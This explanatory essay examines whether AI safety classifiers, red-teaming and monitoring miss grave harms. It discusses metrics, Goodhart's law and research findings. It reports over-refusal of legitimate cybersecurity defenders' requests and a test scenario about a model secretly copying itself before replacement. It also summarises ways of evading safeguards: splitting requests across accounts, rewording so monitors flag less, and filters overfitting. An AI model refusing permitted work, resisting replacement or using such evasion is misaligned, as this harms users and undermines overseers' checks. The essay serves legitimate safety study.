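# Do AI safety checks miss the most serious harms? Classifiers, red-teaming and monitoring examined

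## The claim and the tools it concerns

Critics of current AI safety practice claim that the checks developers run on their systems catch common, easily recognised harms but miss rarer ones that do far more damage. These systems are mostly large language models, programs that answer written instructions with text and can also take actions on a computer when given access to other software.

Insults are easy to detect. If a chatbot calls a user an idiot, the offence is in one sentence, anyone who speaks the language can see it, and a developer can train a filter on thousands of similar sentences. But suppose someone who wants to build a chemical weapon asks, over several weeks and from more than one account, about storing a solvent, ventilating a small room and calibrating a pump. A student or a hobbyist might ask any of these questions. The harm comes from the combined answers, and only a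 reader who sees all of them and knows the chemistry could recognise it.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, list this kind of splitting among the known ways around a model's safeguards. In their example, someone who wants to hot-wire a car asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch, and in another which wires have to touch. They add that many leading models now resist most of the tricks on their list, though people keep finding new ones. A blunt request for bomb-making instructions is grave and easy to spot, so the claim cannot hold for all grave harms, and its accuracy depends largely on how it is worded.

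### Three tools: before, during and after use

Red-teaming, which mostly happens before release, is a deliberate search by people or other models for inputs that make a system fail. Red-teamers work from a set of instructions and produce a collection of failures, often with an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a person or a program scored as having produced a harmful result. Developers also run benchmarks at this stage, which are fixed sets of test questions. Unlike a benchmark, red-teamers can adapt to the system they are testing, but Bengio and colleagues report that what they find can depend on the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that red-team exercises stop as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't show whether anyone could use it.

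A safety classifier is a model that checks each request as it comes in. It scores a prompt, a reply or an action for harmfulness, and blocks or flags anything above a threshold. Its designers give it a list of harm categories, such as harassment or weapons, and a harm outside the list has no score of its own. Bengio and colleagues rate such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but note that they require extra computing and that some attacks still get through.

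Monitoring is the review of a system's real use, either as it happens or afterwards. People, models or both review the record of what users typed and what the system did, and flag cases for a closer look. A flag may lead to a decision to close an account or shut something down. Monitoring overlaps with classifiers, because a classifier can supply the flags that human reviewers work through.

### How to measure a miss

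The table below uses invented numbers. A classifier reads a million conversations, of which 1,000 are truly harmful, and 10 of those are grave.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, minor | 898 | 92 | 990 |
| Harmful, grave | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of truly harmful cases that the tool catches, here 900 of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, here 9,990 of 999,000, or 1%. Despite these good figures, precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly harmful, is only about 8%, because harmless conversations are so much more numerous. A reviewer would see about eleven false alarms for every real case. The harm rate is the share of trials of a stated kind, here conversations, that produce a harmful result. It is 0.1%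 without the classifier and 0.01% if the developer blocks everything that the classifier flags.

Those figures leave out severity, which is how much damage a single case does. Recall is 91% on the minor harms in the table and 20% on the grave ones. If one grave case does as much damage as a thousand minor ones, the classifier stops 90% of the harmful cases but only about 26% of the damage. A developer who published only the overall recall would be giving readers an accurate but misleading figure.

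Coverage is the share of the possible harms, or of the system's activity, that a check examines. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the main aim of red-teaming in terms of coverage, as a comprehensive view of a system's "harm surface". The classifier in the table checked every conversation. If it had checked only the English ones, the table would omit the rest, and the classifier's recall would look just as good.

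In real tables, reviewers can count and check the flagged cases, but nobody knows how many harmful cases the tool let through. Measuring recall therefore requires a separate set of cases whose harmfulness someone has established by other means.

The threshold for severe harm also matters. Google DeepMind has described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and leaves the exact threshold for society to decide. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found no formal definition and no thresholds in the safety argument it examined. It notes that one would expect specific patient outcomes in medicine and a scale of injuries in the car industry. The company's wording also excludes any harm that happens regularly. A fatal crash of a self-driving car does not qualify, since human drivers cause such crashes all the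 time. This makes severe harms rare by definition, so their rarity cannot be presented as a finding. Damage per case is a better measure for testing the claim, because it leaves open how often the damage occurs.

### Three versions of the claim

The mildest version of the claim is that the tools miss some grave harms. One well-documented case is enough to establish this, and few people in the field would deny it; Bengio and colleagues say that no combination of safeguards is perfectly reliable. But a tool that caught grave harms far more reliably than minor ones could still miss some, so this version does little to support the charge that developers have tuned their checks to the wrong things.

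A stronger, comparative version says that the tools catch grave harms less often than minor ones. To test it, one needs recall at each level of severity, for the same tool, on cases that are about equally well disguised. (A set that pits blunt insults against carefully hidden weapons questions would show only that disguise works.)

One result counts against the comparative version, though not heavily. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that simulated attacks on every model tested succeeded least often in the domain of physical harm. The paper considers this consistent with safety training that focuses more on physical dangers, including weapons of mass destruction, than on psychological harm or intellectual property. But attack success reflects what a model refuses to do, not a detector's recall. The study also relied on another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to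 decide which attacks had succeeded. If that model was worse at recognising physical harms, the low success rate could partly reflect the detection failure in dispute. The paper warns that another classifier could have produced completely different values.

The most damaging version of the claim is that raising the tools' scores does not reduce the grave harms, or even makes them worse. Testing this requires more than a single measurement. Someone has to raise a score and then assess grave outcomes using a measure that played no part in the tuning. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) offers a partial example. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to make hostile statements about a demographic group, yet such models still show subtler biases in the words and ideas they associate with different people. Scores on a test for hostile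 statements would improve while the subtler bias remained. This supports the claim that raising scores does not reduce the harm, but not that it makes the harm worse, and it leaves open whether the subtler bias is the graver of the two.

Casper and colleagues also cite a review by Ren and colleagues, who found that scores on many harmlessness benchmarks mostly tracked a model's general capability. A rising score on such a test may mean only that the model has become more capable. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a benchmark can return the same score every time while covering too little of what it is meant to measure, so repeating the test will not expose the problem.

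### Four places where a harm slips through

The would-be weapon builder from the opening could get past a developer's checks at four different points, and each calls for its own repair.

A check may miss a serious harm because nobody looked for it, in which case the remedy is a wider search. The developer may have had no category or test for the harm, or may never have searched the part of the traffic where it occurred. Some of these gaps result from policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's criteria for choosing which harms to track. One criterion is "Measurable", which means the developer must be able to build or adopt a test that closely tracks the potential for severe harm. There is a case for this rule, since a company can hardly set a limit on something it can't measure, but it also means that a severe harm without a good test may stay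 off the list. The same assessment gives 0% for open-ended red-teaming to a framework that describes no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before release.

Perhaps the tool ran but did not trigger. The classifier scored each question about solvents and pumps low and could not combine the scores. Of the four failures, recall in the table measures only this one. Fixing it requires a better detector, or one that covers more than a single exchange at a time.

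The tool may also have flagged the case, but the reviewer did not recognise the harm. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports swings of 100 points in human raters' harm ratings for prompts with the same dangerous content but different wording. The paper adds that raters without training in nuclear engineering or computer security may be unable to judge technical answers at all. Such reviewers need expertise or access to an expert, because a more sensitive classifier would only send them more cases they cannot assess.

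Last, the reviewer may have understood the warning, but nobody acted on it. Casper and colleagues recall the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. They write that the earlier successes were one reason engineers neglected the safety warnings. Detection had worked in that case. It helps to have a rule about who must respond to a warning, how fast, and with what authority to stop things.

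### Who makes the argument, and who disputes it

The argument is usually called the streetlight effect, after an old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan wrote of "the principle of the drunkard's search" in 1964, and social scientists have used the image ever since.

*The Field of AI Alignment*, a 2024 blog post, applied the streetlight joke to research into AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. It imagines two newcomers to the field. Alice takes up a hard problem, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves. Bob takes up an easier one, produces small but tangible results, and keeps his funding. If this happens across a field, most of the work goes to easy problems, whether or not they matter. The post assumes that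 alignment research has this fault rather than trying to prove it, and concedes that under its own model the easy problems might be the right ones. A reviewer on the same site replied that much of this streetlighting is researchers rightly favouring tractable problems, but granted that it is sometimes a real fault. The post's criticism is about the choice of research problems, which is a separate matter from the checks on a released product.

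*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) comes closer to those checks. It criticizes tests that describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. One benchmark casts the model as a babysitter and offers it two actions, exposing the child to something lethal or keeping the child safe. An AI agent, meaning a model with software around it that lets it act, has to work from messier input. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe an office agent that receives lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, gossip about rival companies and a cheerful email mentioning that a new model will replace the current one tomorrow. The questionnaire version spells out the threat and asks the model whether it will secretly copy itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum also presented the argument in a talk, *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*.

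They argue that we can learn little about the agent from answers to the questionnaire, because the two settings differ in their inputs, available actions, length of interaction and internal processing. They cite experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried them out as agents. They call this evidence preliminary. They also note that questionnaires are appealing because they are cheap to run and easy to mark.

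*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) makes the claim most directly for red-teaming, saying that current practice reflects "narrow slices of AI risk" that are easy to measure, fit regulatory requirements or have caused public controversy. Controversial harms may also be grave, so narrowness alone does not show that red teams look at the wrong things. Casper and colleagues make a similar argument about evidence for regulation, where harms are overlooked because they are hard to study. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) add that tests can show a model has at least a certain level of capability but can never rule out that it has more.

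Opponents of the claim mostly defend measurement. *twitter thread on ai safety evals*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, judges proposed tests by four criteria, the first being whether the thing can be measured with scientific rigour. It argues that a model's economic or scientific impact depends on the world around the model, so trying to predict that impact from tests on the model alone will often give worthless results. This is a serious objection to any plan that would only replace easy tests with ambitious ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young are closer to this position than their talk's title suggests. They object to reading a questionnaire score as a measure of safety in general, but they accept that a well-designed questionnaire may be a valid test of a narrow risk inside a chat window.

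## Why ease of detection and severity may come apart

The severity of a harm depends on what happens after an exchange with an AI system, but a detector analyzes only the exchange. Severity alone therefore does not make a harm harder to detect. If safety tools do worse on severe harms, some other factor must link severity to difficulty of detection. Critics have proposed several such factors, but the evidence for them is uneven.

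### Few labels for rare harms

A safety classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and rare harms provide few examples. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI faced this problem while building a filter for sexual, hateful, violent, harassing and self-harm content. In a random sample of the company's traffic, about 97% of messages were harmless and 0.03% contained hateful threats or calls for violence, so someone labelling 10,000 random messages would find about three examples of the latter.

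An early model trained only on public data scored 0.063 on self-harm, where a perfect detector scores 1. (The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the precision averaged over every level of recall.) The team then had people label messages that its current model flagged as harmful or was unsure about, which made hateful threats 22 times as common in the new batch. A language model wrote artificial examples for categories that still had too few. With the artificial examples and labelled traffic added, the self-harm score rose to 0.621.

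The table sets each category's share of random traffic against the later model's score.

| Category | Share of random traffic | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 0.943 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 0.453 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 0.640 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 0.443 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 0.911 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 0.843 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 0.621 |
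| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.851 |

The scores in the table do not fall steadily as the categories become rarer. Harassment is the second most common category but has the second-lowest score, while hateful threats, the rarest, have the third-highest. The scores show no clear pattern by severity either. OpenAI treated three of the categories as the most severe forms of wider ones. Compared with the corresponding wider category, the model did slightly worse on sexual content involving minors, slightly better on hateful threats and much worse on extremely graphic violence. The score for hateful threats may be unreliable, because a random sample the size of OpenAI's validation set, about 5,500 messages, would contain only one or two of them. The system is also old, and its categories did not include weapons or cyberattacks.

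Later developers have tried to correct the label shortage. *DT-Guard* (2026) resampled its training data so that common harms would not crowd out sparse but important ones. *TWGuard* (2026) compared two versions of a filter for Taiwanese users, one trained on the natural mix, in which 7.2% of examples were unsafe, and one on a balanced mix. The balanced version had slightly higher recall but more false alarms. In a classifier of terrorist attacks, *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) found that models differed most on the three rarest attack types, which made up 1.7% of the data. These results suggest that label shortage is a real handicap, but that developers can do a lot about it once they know which harm is short of labels.

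### What an average hides

The next mechanism concerns the score. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a tool has the following record in one month.

| Kind of case | Cases | Severity of each | Recall | Total harm | Harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages | 10,000 | 1 | 95% | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Help with fraud | 500 | 50 | 70% | 25,000 | 17,500 |
| Mass-casualty help | 0.1 (expected) | 1,000,000 | 50% | 100,000 | 50,000 |
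| Total | 10,500.1 | | | 135,000 | 77,000 |

An expected 0.1 cases a month means one case every ten months on average. The tool catches 94% of cases but only 57% of the expected harm. Raising recall on mass-casualty help from 50% to 95% would increase the share of harm caught to about 90%, while the share of cases caught would stay at 94%. Perfecting the detection of abuse would increase the share of cases caught to 99%, but the tool would still catch only 57% of the harm. A team that judged the tool by the share of cases caught would therefore work on abuse.

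The share of harm caught depends heavily on a guess about how severe a mass-casualty case is. If the severity is 100,000 instead of a million, the original tool catches 71% of the harm. Counting every case equally can hide a weakness on grave harms, but it can also make a tool look worse than it is. A tool with 80% recall on abuse and 99% on mass-casualty help would catch about 80% of cases and 92% of the harm.

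AI safety tests commonly count failures without grading their severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. Some developers do grade severity. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) grades failures on four levels that combine severity with likelihood, and reports whether the remaining failures have become milder.

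Medicine is a better place to check what averages hide, because doctors know which cases are dangerous. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested models that answer questions about chest X-rays, using equal numbers of positive cases for seven findings. MedGemma had the highest overall accuracy, about 70%. It found 95% of cases of atelectasis, in which part of a lung deflates, but only 38% of cases of pneumothorax, a lung collapse that can kill within hours if untreated. Lingshu had a lower overall accuracy, 62%, but found 67% of the same pneumothorax cases. Choosing by overall accuracy would therefore favour the model that missed more of them. MedGemma's 95% also overstates how well it detects atelectasis, since it wrongly reported the condition in about 68% of the X-rays without it.

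An average can hide a similar gap inside a single diagnosis. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a pneumothorax detector that scored 0.87 overall, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 on patients who had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 on those without one. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, and 80% of the positive X-rays contained one. But patients who already have a drain are usually out of danger. The detector therefore did worst on the patients whose lives were at risk, the same pattern that critics suspect in AI safety tools.

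### Goodhart's law

A misleading average does more damage when people work to raise it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 work on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark, and Marilyn Strathern popularised it in 1997 as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

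*Embedded Agency* (2019), drawing on a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, describes four ways a measure can diverge from its goal. In the simplest, the measure tracks the goal imperfectly, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone. In another, the measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. A measure may also be correlated with the goal without causing it, so that raising the measure does not advance the goal. Finally, other people may game the measure. A developer who trains a filter on the questions used to test it could run into several of these problems at once.

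Two mathematical papers ask when chasing a measure becomes harmful: *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) and Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Both write the measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ:

M = G + ξ

For a safety filter, M might be its test score, G the harm it prevents, and ξ whatever raises the score without preventing harm, such as memorised test questions. The papers represent growing pressure on the score by considering only cases in which M exceeds a threshold m, and then raising m.

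Suppose first that G and ξ are independent and follow bell curves with variances a and b, where a is larger. Among cases that score above the threshold m, the expected value of G is then close to m × a/(a + b). With a = 4 and b = 1, about four fifths of each further gain in score is a real gain in G. The score becomes less useful for ranking the top cases, because its correlation with the goal among them shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign form of Goodhart's law, since the goal still improves.

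The outcome is worse if the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. A very high score then most likely reflects a huge discrepancy. In the weak form of the law, the goal stays below its maximum however high the score goes, while in the strong form it falls to its minimum. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form in which large discrepancies tend to occur where the goal is low, so selecting for a high score selects for a low goal. In this example, however, the goal falls faster when the discrepancy's tail is lighter, so how the goal and the discrepancy depend on each other matters as well as the tail.

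These two forms correspond to the most damaging version of the critics' claim, that higher scores fail to reduce grave harm or even increase it. Both outcomes are mathematically possible, but which form applies to safety scores depends on the real discrepancy, and Majka and El-Mhamdi leave measuring such tails to future work.

There is direct evidence that scores drift from what they should measure. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the filter that did best on published test prompts did far worse on new ones. The paper suggests that the filter may have overfitted, possibly because it had seen the published prompts in training. However, this result compares familiar prompts with unfamiliar ones, not minor harms with grave ones. *EvalSafetyGap* uses Goodhart's law to organise failures that may have different causes,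 not as a single explanation for them. A developer that made recall on weapons requests its headline figure would also face Goodhart's law, but its effort would at least go towards preventing a grave harm.

### Offenders who adapt

Critics also argue that people with the worst intentions are the most careful, and that they learn what gets flagged and avoid it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), in its summary of Goodhart's law, includes adversaries who game a measure. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) similarly argues that people will game a measure once they know important decisions depend on it. It adds that secrecy is a poor solution, because outsiders who don't know a system's metrics can't fully analyse how it works.

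These general arguments don't establish that more serious offenders escape detection more often, and there is some reason to expect the opposite. A person who needs a chatbot's help to make a weapon probably lacks training and may not know which words would reveal the plan. A professional chemist could disguise the request better but has less need for the help.

But evasion may not take much skill. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) tested seven monitors and found that all of them caught requests the model would refuse more often than requests it would answer. When Karne made harmful requests less explicit without changing their aim, the model answered more of them and the monitors flagged fewer. Retraining narrowed the gap. Anyone can phrase a request indirectly, whether they are planning petty fraud or a poisoning, so the result shows that wording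 affects detection but not whether more severe harms are harder to detect. Of all the mechanisms, the claim that the worst offenders are the best at hiding has the least support.

### Harms that need an expert or a long view

Some grave harms are hard to recognise even when nobody is hiding anything. Untrained raters may be unable to judge a technical answer, and experts can disagree. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, for example, notes that biosecurity specialists differ over how much risk AI adds. Hiring experts may therefore improve the labels but still leave disagreement about them.

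*ReasoningShield* (2025) partly supports this mechanism and partly contradicts it. The paper describes a classifier that sorts the written reasoning of other models into safe, potentially harmful and harmful. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91.9% on harmful examples and 82.4% on potentially harmful ones, so it detected the graver class better, contrary to what critics would predict. But the boundary between the classes depends on how specific and complete the information is as well as on severity, so the harmful examples were probably also more obvious. The test set left out examples on which no two of three annotators agreed, which may have removed some of the hardest cases. The potentially harmful examples that the classifier wrongly labelled safe often involved misinformation that only outside knowledge could expose.

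Other harms appear only in aggregate or after a delay, sometimes of months, but a filter has to classify each exchange immediately. Without evidence that an exchange was harmful, there is no label to train the filter on. Most tests share this limit. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the benchmarks they reviewed used isolated, single-turn interactions.

This mechanism seems well founded for some grave harms, such as help with a pathogen or a slow campaign of manipulation, but it does not apply to all of them. A reader needs no expertise to recognize an explicit plan to bomb a station, but may need it to spot a minor harm such as a misleading claim about a vitamin.

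### A proven case from cancer screening

Cancer screening is more likely to find the less dangerous cases. A breast tumour is usually visible on a mammogram for some time before it causes symptoms, a period called its sojourn time. *The screening mammography paradox* explains that aggressive tumours have shorter sojourn times because they grow faster. Screening finds tumours in proportion to their sojourn times, so slow-growing tumours are overrepresented among those it finds, an effect statisticians call length-biased sampling.

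Suppose women are screened every two years with a test that never misses a visible tumour. Screening will catch every slow tumour that stays visible for two years, but a fast one that stays visible for six months has a one-in-four chance of being caught. Out of 100 of each, screening finds all the slow tumours and 25 of the fast ones. The other 75 cause symptoms between appointments.

Data from breast cancer screening fit this account. *Use of population-based cancer registry data to evaluate organized breast cancer screening*, a review of European programmes, reports that cancers found by screening were smaller and less advanced than those that surfaced between screenings. Part of that difference arises because screening finds any tumour earlier. The review also found that cancers surfacing between screenings were more often high-grade and grew more actively. Early detection explains these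 biological differences less easily.

The bias depends on the time between examinations. According to *Histopathologic indicators of breast cancer biology*, screening theory predicts that the bias is greatest in the first round and may almost vanish by the third if the rounds are close together. In the paper's cohort it seemed to persist, perhaps because the interval was too long for the fastest-growing tumours. *Recovery of the breast screening programme following pandemic-related delays* modelled slow tumours with an average sojourn time of five years. At 60% attendance, screening every three years found 222 of these tumours per 10,000 women invited, compared with 204 when screening was every five years.

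AI checks share some of these conditions. Periodic audits, red-team exercises and reviews of sampled conversations all run at intervals or cover only a fraction of the traffic, so they are more likely to miss brief misuse. If reviewers read a random 1% of messages, they have a 63% chance of seeing at least one message from an offender who sends 100, but only a 5% chance if the offender sends five. A classifier that processes every message doesn't have these gaps, so there must be another reason for the harms it misses.

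Rapid growth makes a tumour more deadly and shortens the time in which screening can detect it, but nothing comparable links brief AI misuse to grave misuse. A single question might supply the missing step in an attack, but someone who asks questions for weeks while trying to build a weapon gives a reviewer many chances to notice. People who misuse AI can also change their behaviour to avoid detection, which tumours can't do. Doctors can count the tumours that screening misses because they usually cause symptoms eventually, whereas a developer may never hear of the misuse its tools missed.

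Doctors can at least estimate length bias. *An ongoing case-control study to evaluate the NHS breast screening programme* describes a plan to estimate it by assuming two hidden groups of tumours, one of them both easier to detect and less often fatal. It also describes overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would otherwise never have come to light in the patient's lifetime, as the extreme form of length bias. Similarly, when a monitor flags a request the model would have refused anyway, the catch adds to the monitor's recall without preventing any harm.

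### Why grave harms may be easier to catch

Severe harms can also be easier to detect, because they attract more money and attention. Some developers run dedicated classifiers for weapons-related requests. Even in 2022, three of the eight outputs of OpenAI's filter were for the most severe forms of sexual, hateful and violent content. This effort probably helps most with severe harms that developers already have in mind, and does little to detect one that nobody has listed.

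Severity can also make a case easier to detect. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who found the weakness on untreated lungs, also studied a hip fracture detector. It caught 99.6% of severely displaced fractures and 90% of subtle ones, though only 38 fractures were subtle. A blunt request for bomb-making instructions is likewise both severe and easy to detect.

A rare harm with a distinctive sign may also be easier to detect than a common harm without one. In a set of limb X-rays from the same study, metal implants made up about 11% of the abnormal cases and degenerative joint disease 43%. The detector scored 0.98 on the implants and 0.76 on the joint disease, because metal stands out in an X-ray much more than worn joints do.

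The balance between these pressures differs from tool to tool. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested 19 safety filters in eight domains and found that they specialised, doing well in some domains and poorly in others. One of them, Azure Content Safety, caught about 13% of the unsafe cases in one part of the benchmark and none in another. Each tool therefore has to be tested to find out whether it misses grave harms more often than minor ones.

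## Safety classifiers: what they learn to catch

Most developers build a safety classifier by writing a policy that lists the harms, collecting examples and labeling them according to the policy, training a model to reproduce the labels, and then choosing a threshold. Each step can make the classifier more likely to miss a grave harm, often for reasons unrelated to the harm's severity.

### The policy and the examples

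Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published much of the process for its classifiers against weapons misuse. The process in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the forbidden topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals and scaling up their production. The permitted topics include high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Without a list of permitted topics, the classifier blocks too much. A harm on neither list has no training examples of its own, so the classifier will catch it only if it resembles something on the forbidden list.

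Filters can detect a listed harm poorly if its category is vaguely defined. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) compared filters of very different sizes on seven harm categories. The stronger filters detected physical harm and sexual content fairly well (F1 scores of 0.63 to 0.78), but every filter scored between 0.29 and 0.42 on three other categories. The largest filter had roughly a hundred times the capacity of the smallest but did little better on these three. The paper attributes the low scores to the category definitions, a problem that more data or a bigger model would not fix. The result also gives some support to developers, since physical harm was among the categories the filters caught best.

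Sharma and colleagues generate examples with a model that has not been trained to refuse requests. It writes questions for each rule, then harmful and harmless answers to them, and further steps translate and paraphrase the results. The labels come from the rules that prompted the text, so a person doesn't need to read each example. This largely solves the shortage of labels for rare harms, because a developer can generate thousands of examples of a request that almost nobody sends. However, real offenders may write quite differently from a model imitating them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to Sharma and colleagues' paper, lists training data closer to real traffic among the possible improvements.

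### The training loss

During training, the classifier gives each example a probability p of being harmful. The loss, which measures how wrong it was, is −log p for a harmful example and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. Training adjusts the classifier to lower the average over all N examples:

L = (1/N) × (loss₁ + loss₂ + … + loss_N)

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 training examples concern nerve agents and 1,000 concern abuse. Raising p, the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, from 10% to 90% on every nerve-agent example lowers the average loss by about 0.0022. Raising it from 90% to 93% on every abuse example lowers the average loss by about 0.0033. A slight improvement on abuse therefore lowers the loss more than learning to recognise nerve agents. The two don't always compete, and a large model may do both. A developer can also add nerve-agent examples or multiply their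 loss by 100, but must first decide that nerve agents should get more weight.

Averaging causes a similar problem within a single reply. Anthropic's classifiers score a reply while the model is still writing it, so that they can cut it off, but the training label covers the whole reply. Imagine two replies with the same harmless opening, one of which later turns dangerous. An ordinary loss pushes the score for the shared opening towards 50%, which is wrong for both. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss at each position t according to the classifier's raw score z there:

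w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / (sum of exp(z / τ) over all positions)

When τ is small, nearly all the weight falls on the passage that looks most harmful, so the harmless opening hardly counts. They also average the raw scores over 16 neighbouring tokens (words or parts of words) so that one odd word does not trigger a block. In their tests, attacks succeeded most often against the version that had neither change.

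### The threshold

Developers usually set the threshold by running the classifier on harmless conversations and picking the value that flags a tolerable share of them. Cunningham and colleagues mostly let the classifier flag 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Karne allowed 1%.

This method sets the threshold without using harmful cases, so it doesn't control recall, the share of harmful messages the classifier catches. Suppose 1% of harmless messages score above 0.8, abuse typically scores 0.95, and a carefully worded question about a toxin scores 0.6. A threshold of 0.8 catches the abuse but misses the toxin question. Lowering it to 0.5 would catch both but might flag 6% of harmless messages, which few companies would accept. The classifier therefore tends to miss the harms that look most like ordinary conversation. If the developer gives toxins a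 separate classifier with its own threshold, it can accept more false alarms there without annoying users who ask about other subjects.

### Recall by category

A filter can have high accuracy, meaning it classifies most cases correctly, but low recall, meaning it misses most of the harmful ones. *SalamahBench* (2026) tested filters on Arabic text and reported both measures for each harm category. On sex-related crimes, Meta's Llama Guard 4 classified 73.3% of responses correctly but caught only 12.1% of the harmful ones. Because 72.5% of the responses were harmless, a filter that passed everything would have been almost as accurate.

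In the same test, the weakest filter caught 5% of harmful responses about suicide and self-harm, Llama Guard 4 caught 23%, and Qwen3Guard caught 92%. Qwen3Guard caught more than 80% of harmful responses in every category, including violent crime and child sexual exploitation, although the samples were small and its true recall in some categories could be nearer 70%. Only some filters are therefore weak on grave harms, and developers can avoid the worst ones by comparing recall in each category.

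Combined scores hide further differences. *RealGuard* (2026) lists F1 scores for an earlier Meta filter, Llama Guard 3, on six public test sets, including 98.9% on HarmBench and 54.0% on ToxicChat. The combined score, which gives larger sets more weight, is 68.8%; a plain average of the six would be 80.0%. In the part of *Poly-Guard* based on a university's rules, a filter called LLM Guard had an average recall of 77.5%. It caught at least 83% of cases in five of the six risk categories but 32% in the sixth.

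Figures sorted by severity, rather than by harm category, are scarce. One set comes from *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on an OpenAI model by thezvi, who reads the company's results as showing that a classifier for misbehaviour by AI agents caught 20 of 21 high-severity cases, but 69% of a wider set of 63 that included borderline ones. This runs against the claim that tools do worse on graver harms. Still, 21 cases are so few that the true recall could be below 80%, and borderline cases are almost by definition harder to classify.

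Refusals by the model itself show a similar pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports how often the model avoided forbidden content in difficult conversations with other safeguards switched off. The flagship version, Sol, avoided it in 97.3% of conversations about sexual content involving minors and 93.4% of those about violent crime, but only 70.8% of those about gore. The gore category covers gratuitously graphic content and excludes help with violence, so the lowest score is for one of the milder harms. The comparison is rough because OpenAI built the test from cases that earlier models had handled badly, and some categories may have harder cases than others.

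### Wording and intent

Two people can use the same words for opposite purposes, particularly in cybersecurity, where defenders study the tools that attackers use. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI analysed 2,390 exchanges from a collegiate competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students put their questions to three models from 2024. Because all the students were defending, every refusal was a false alarm. The study examined the models' own refusals, which developers also train from examples, and involved no separate classifiers.

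The models refused 12.2% of the requests, by the paper's count. That count includes polite deflections and answers too vague to use, though Campbell's summary for general readers, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (2026), calls them all outright refusals. The true rate is probably lower, because the program that counted refusals by matching phrases overcounted them. In a sample of 200 responses, it classed 50% as refusals, while human readers classed 35% as refusals.

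The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They also refused more often when students said they were authorised, 21.8% of the time compared with 11.6% when they didn't. When a request contained both an attack-like word and a statement of authorisation, they refused 50% of the time. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means closing off weak points before an attack, and none of the requests about analysing logs.

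Most of these comparisons are between different requests, so the students who wrote "exploit" may also have been asking for riskier things. The finding on authorisation has better support, because the researchers also rewrote requests to remove the claim of authorisation while keeping the technical content, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to treat such claims as a sign of an attack because attackers often make false ones, which would be a reasonable inference from text alone.

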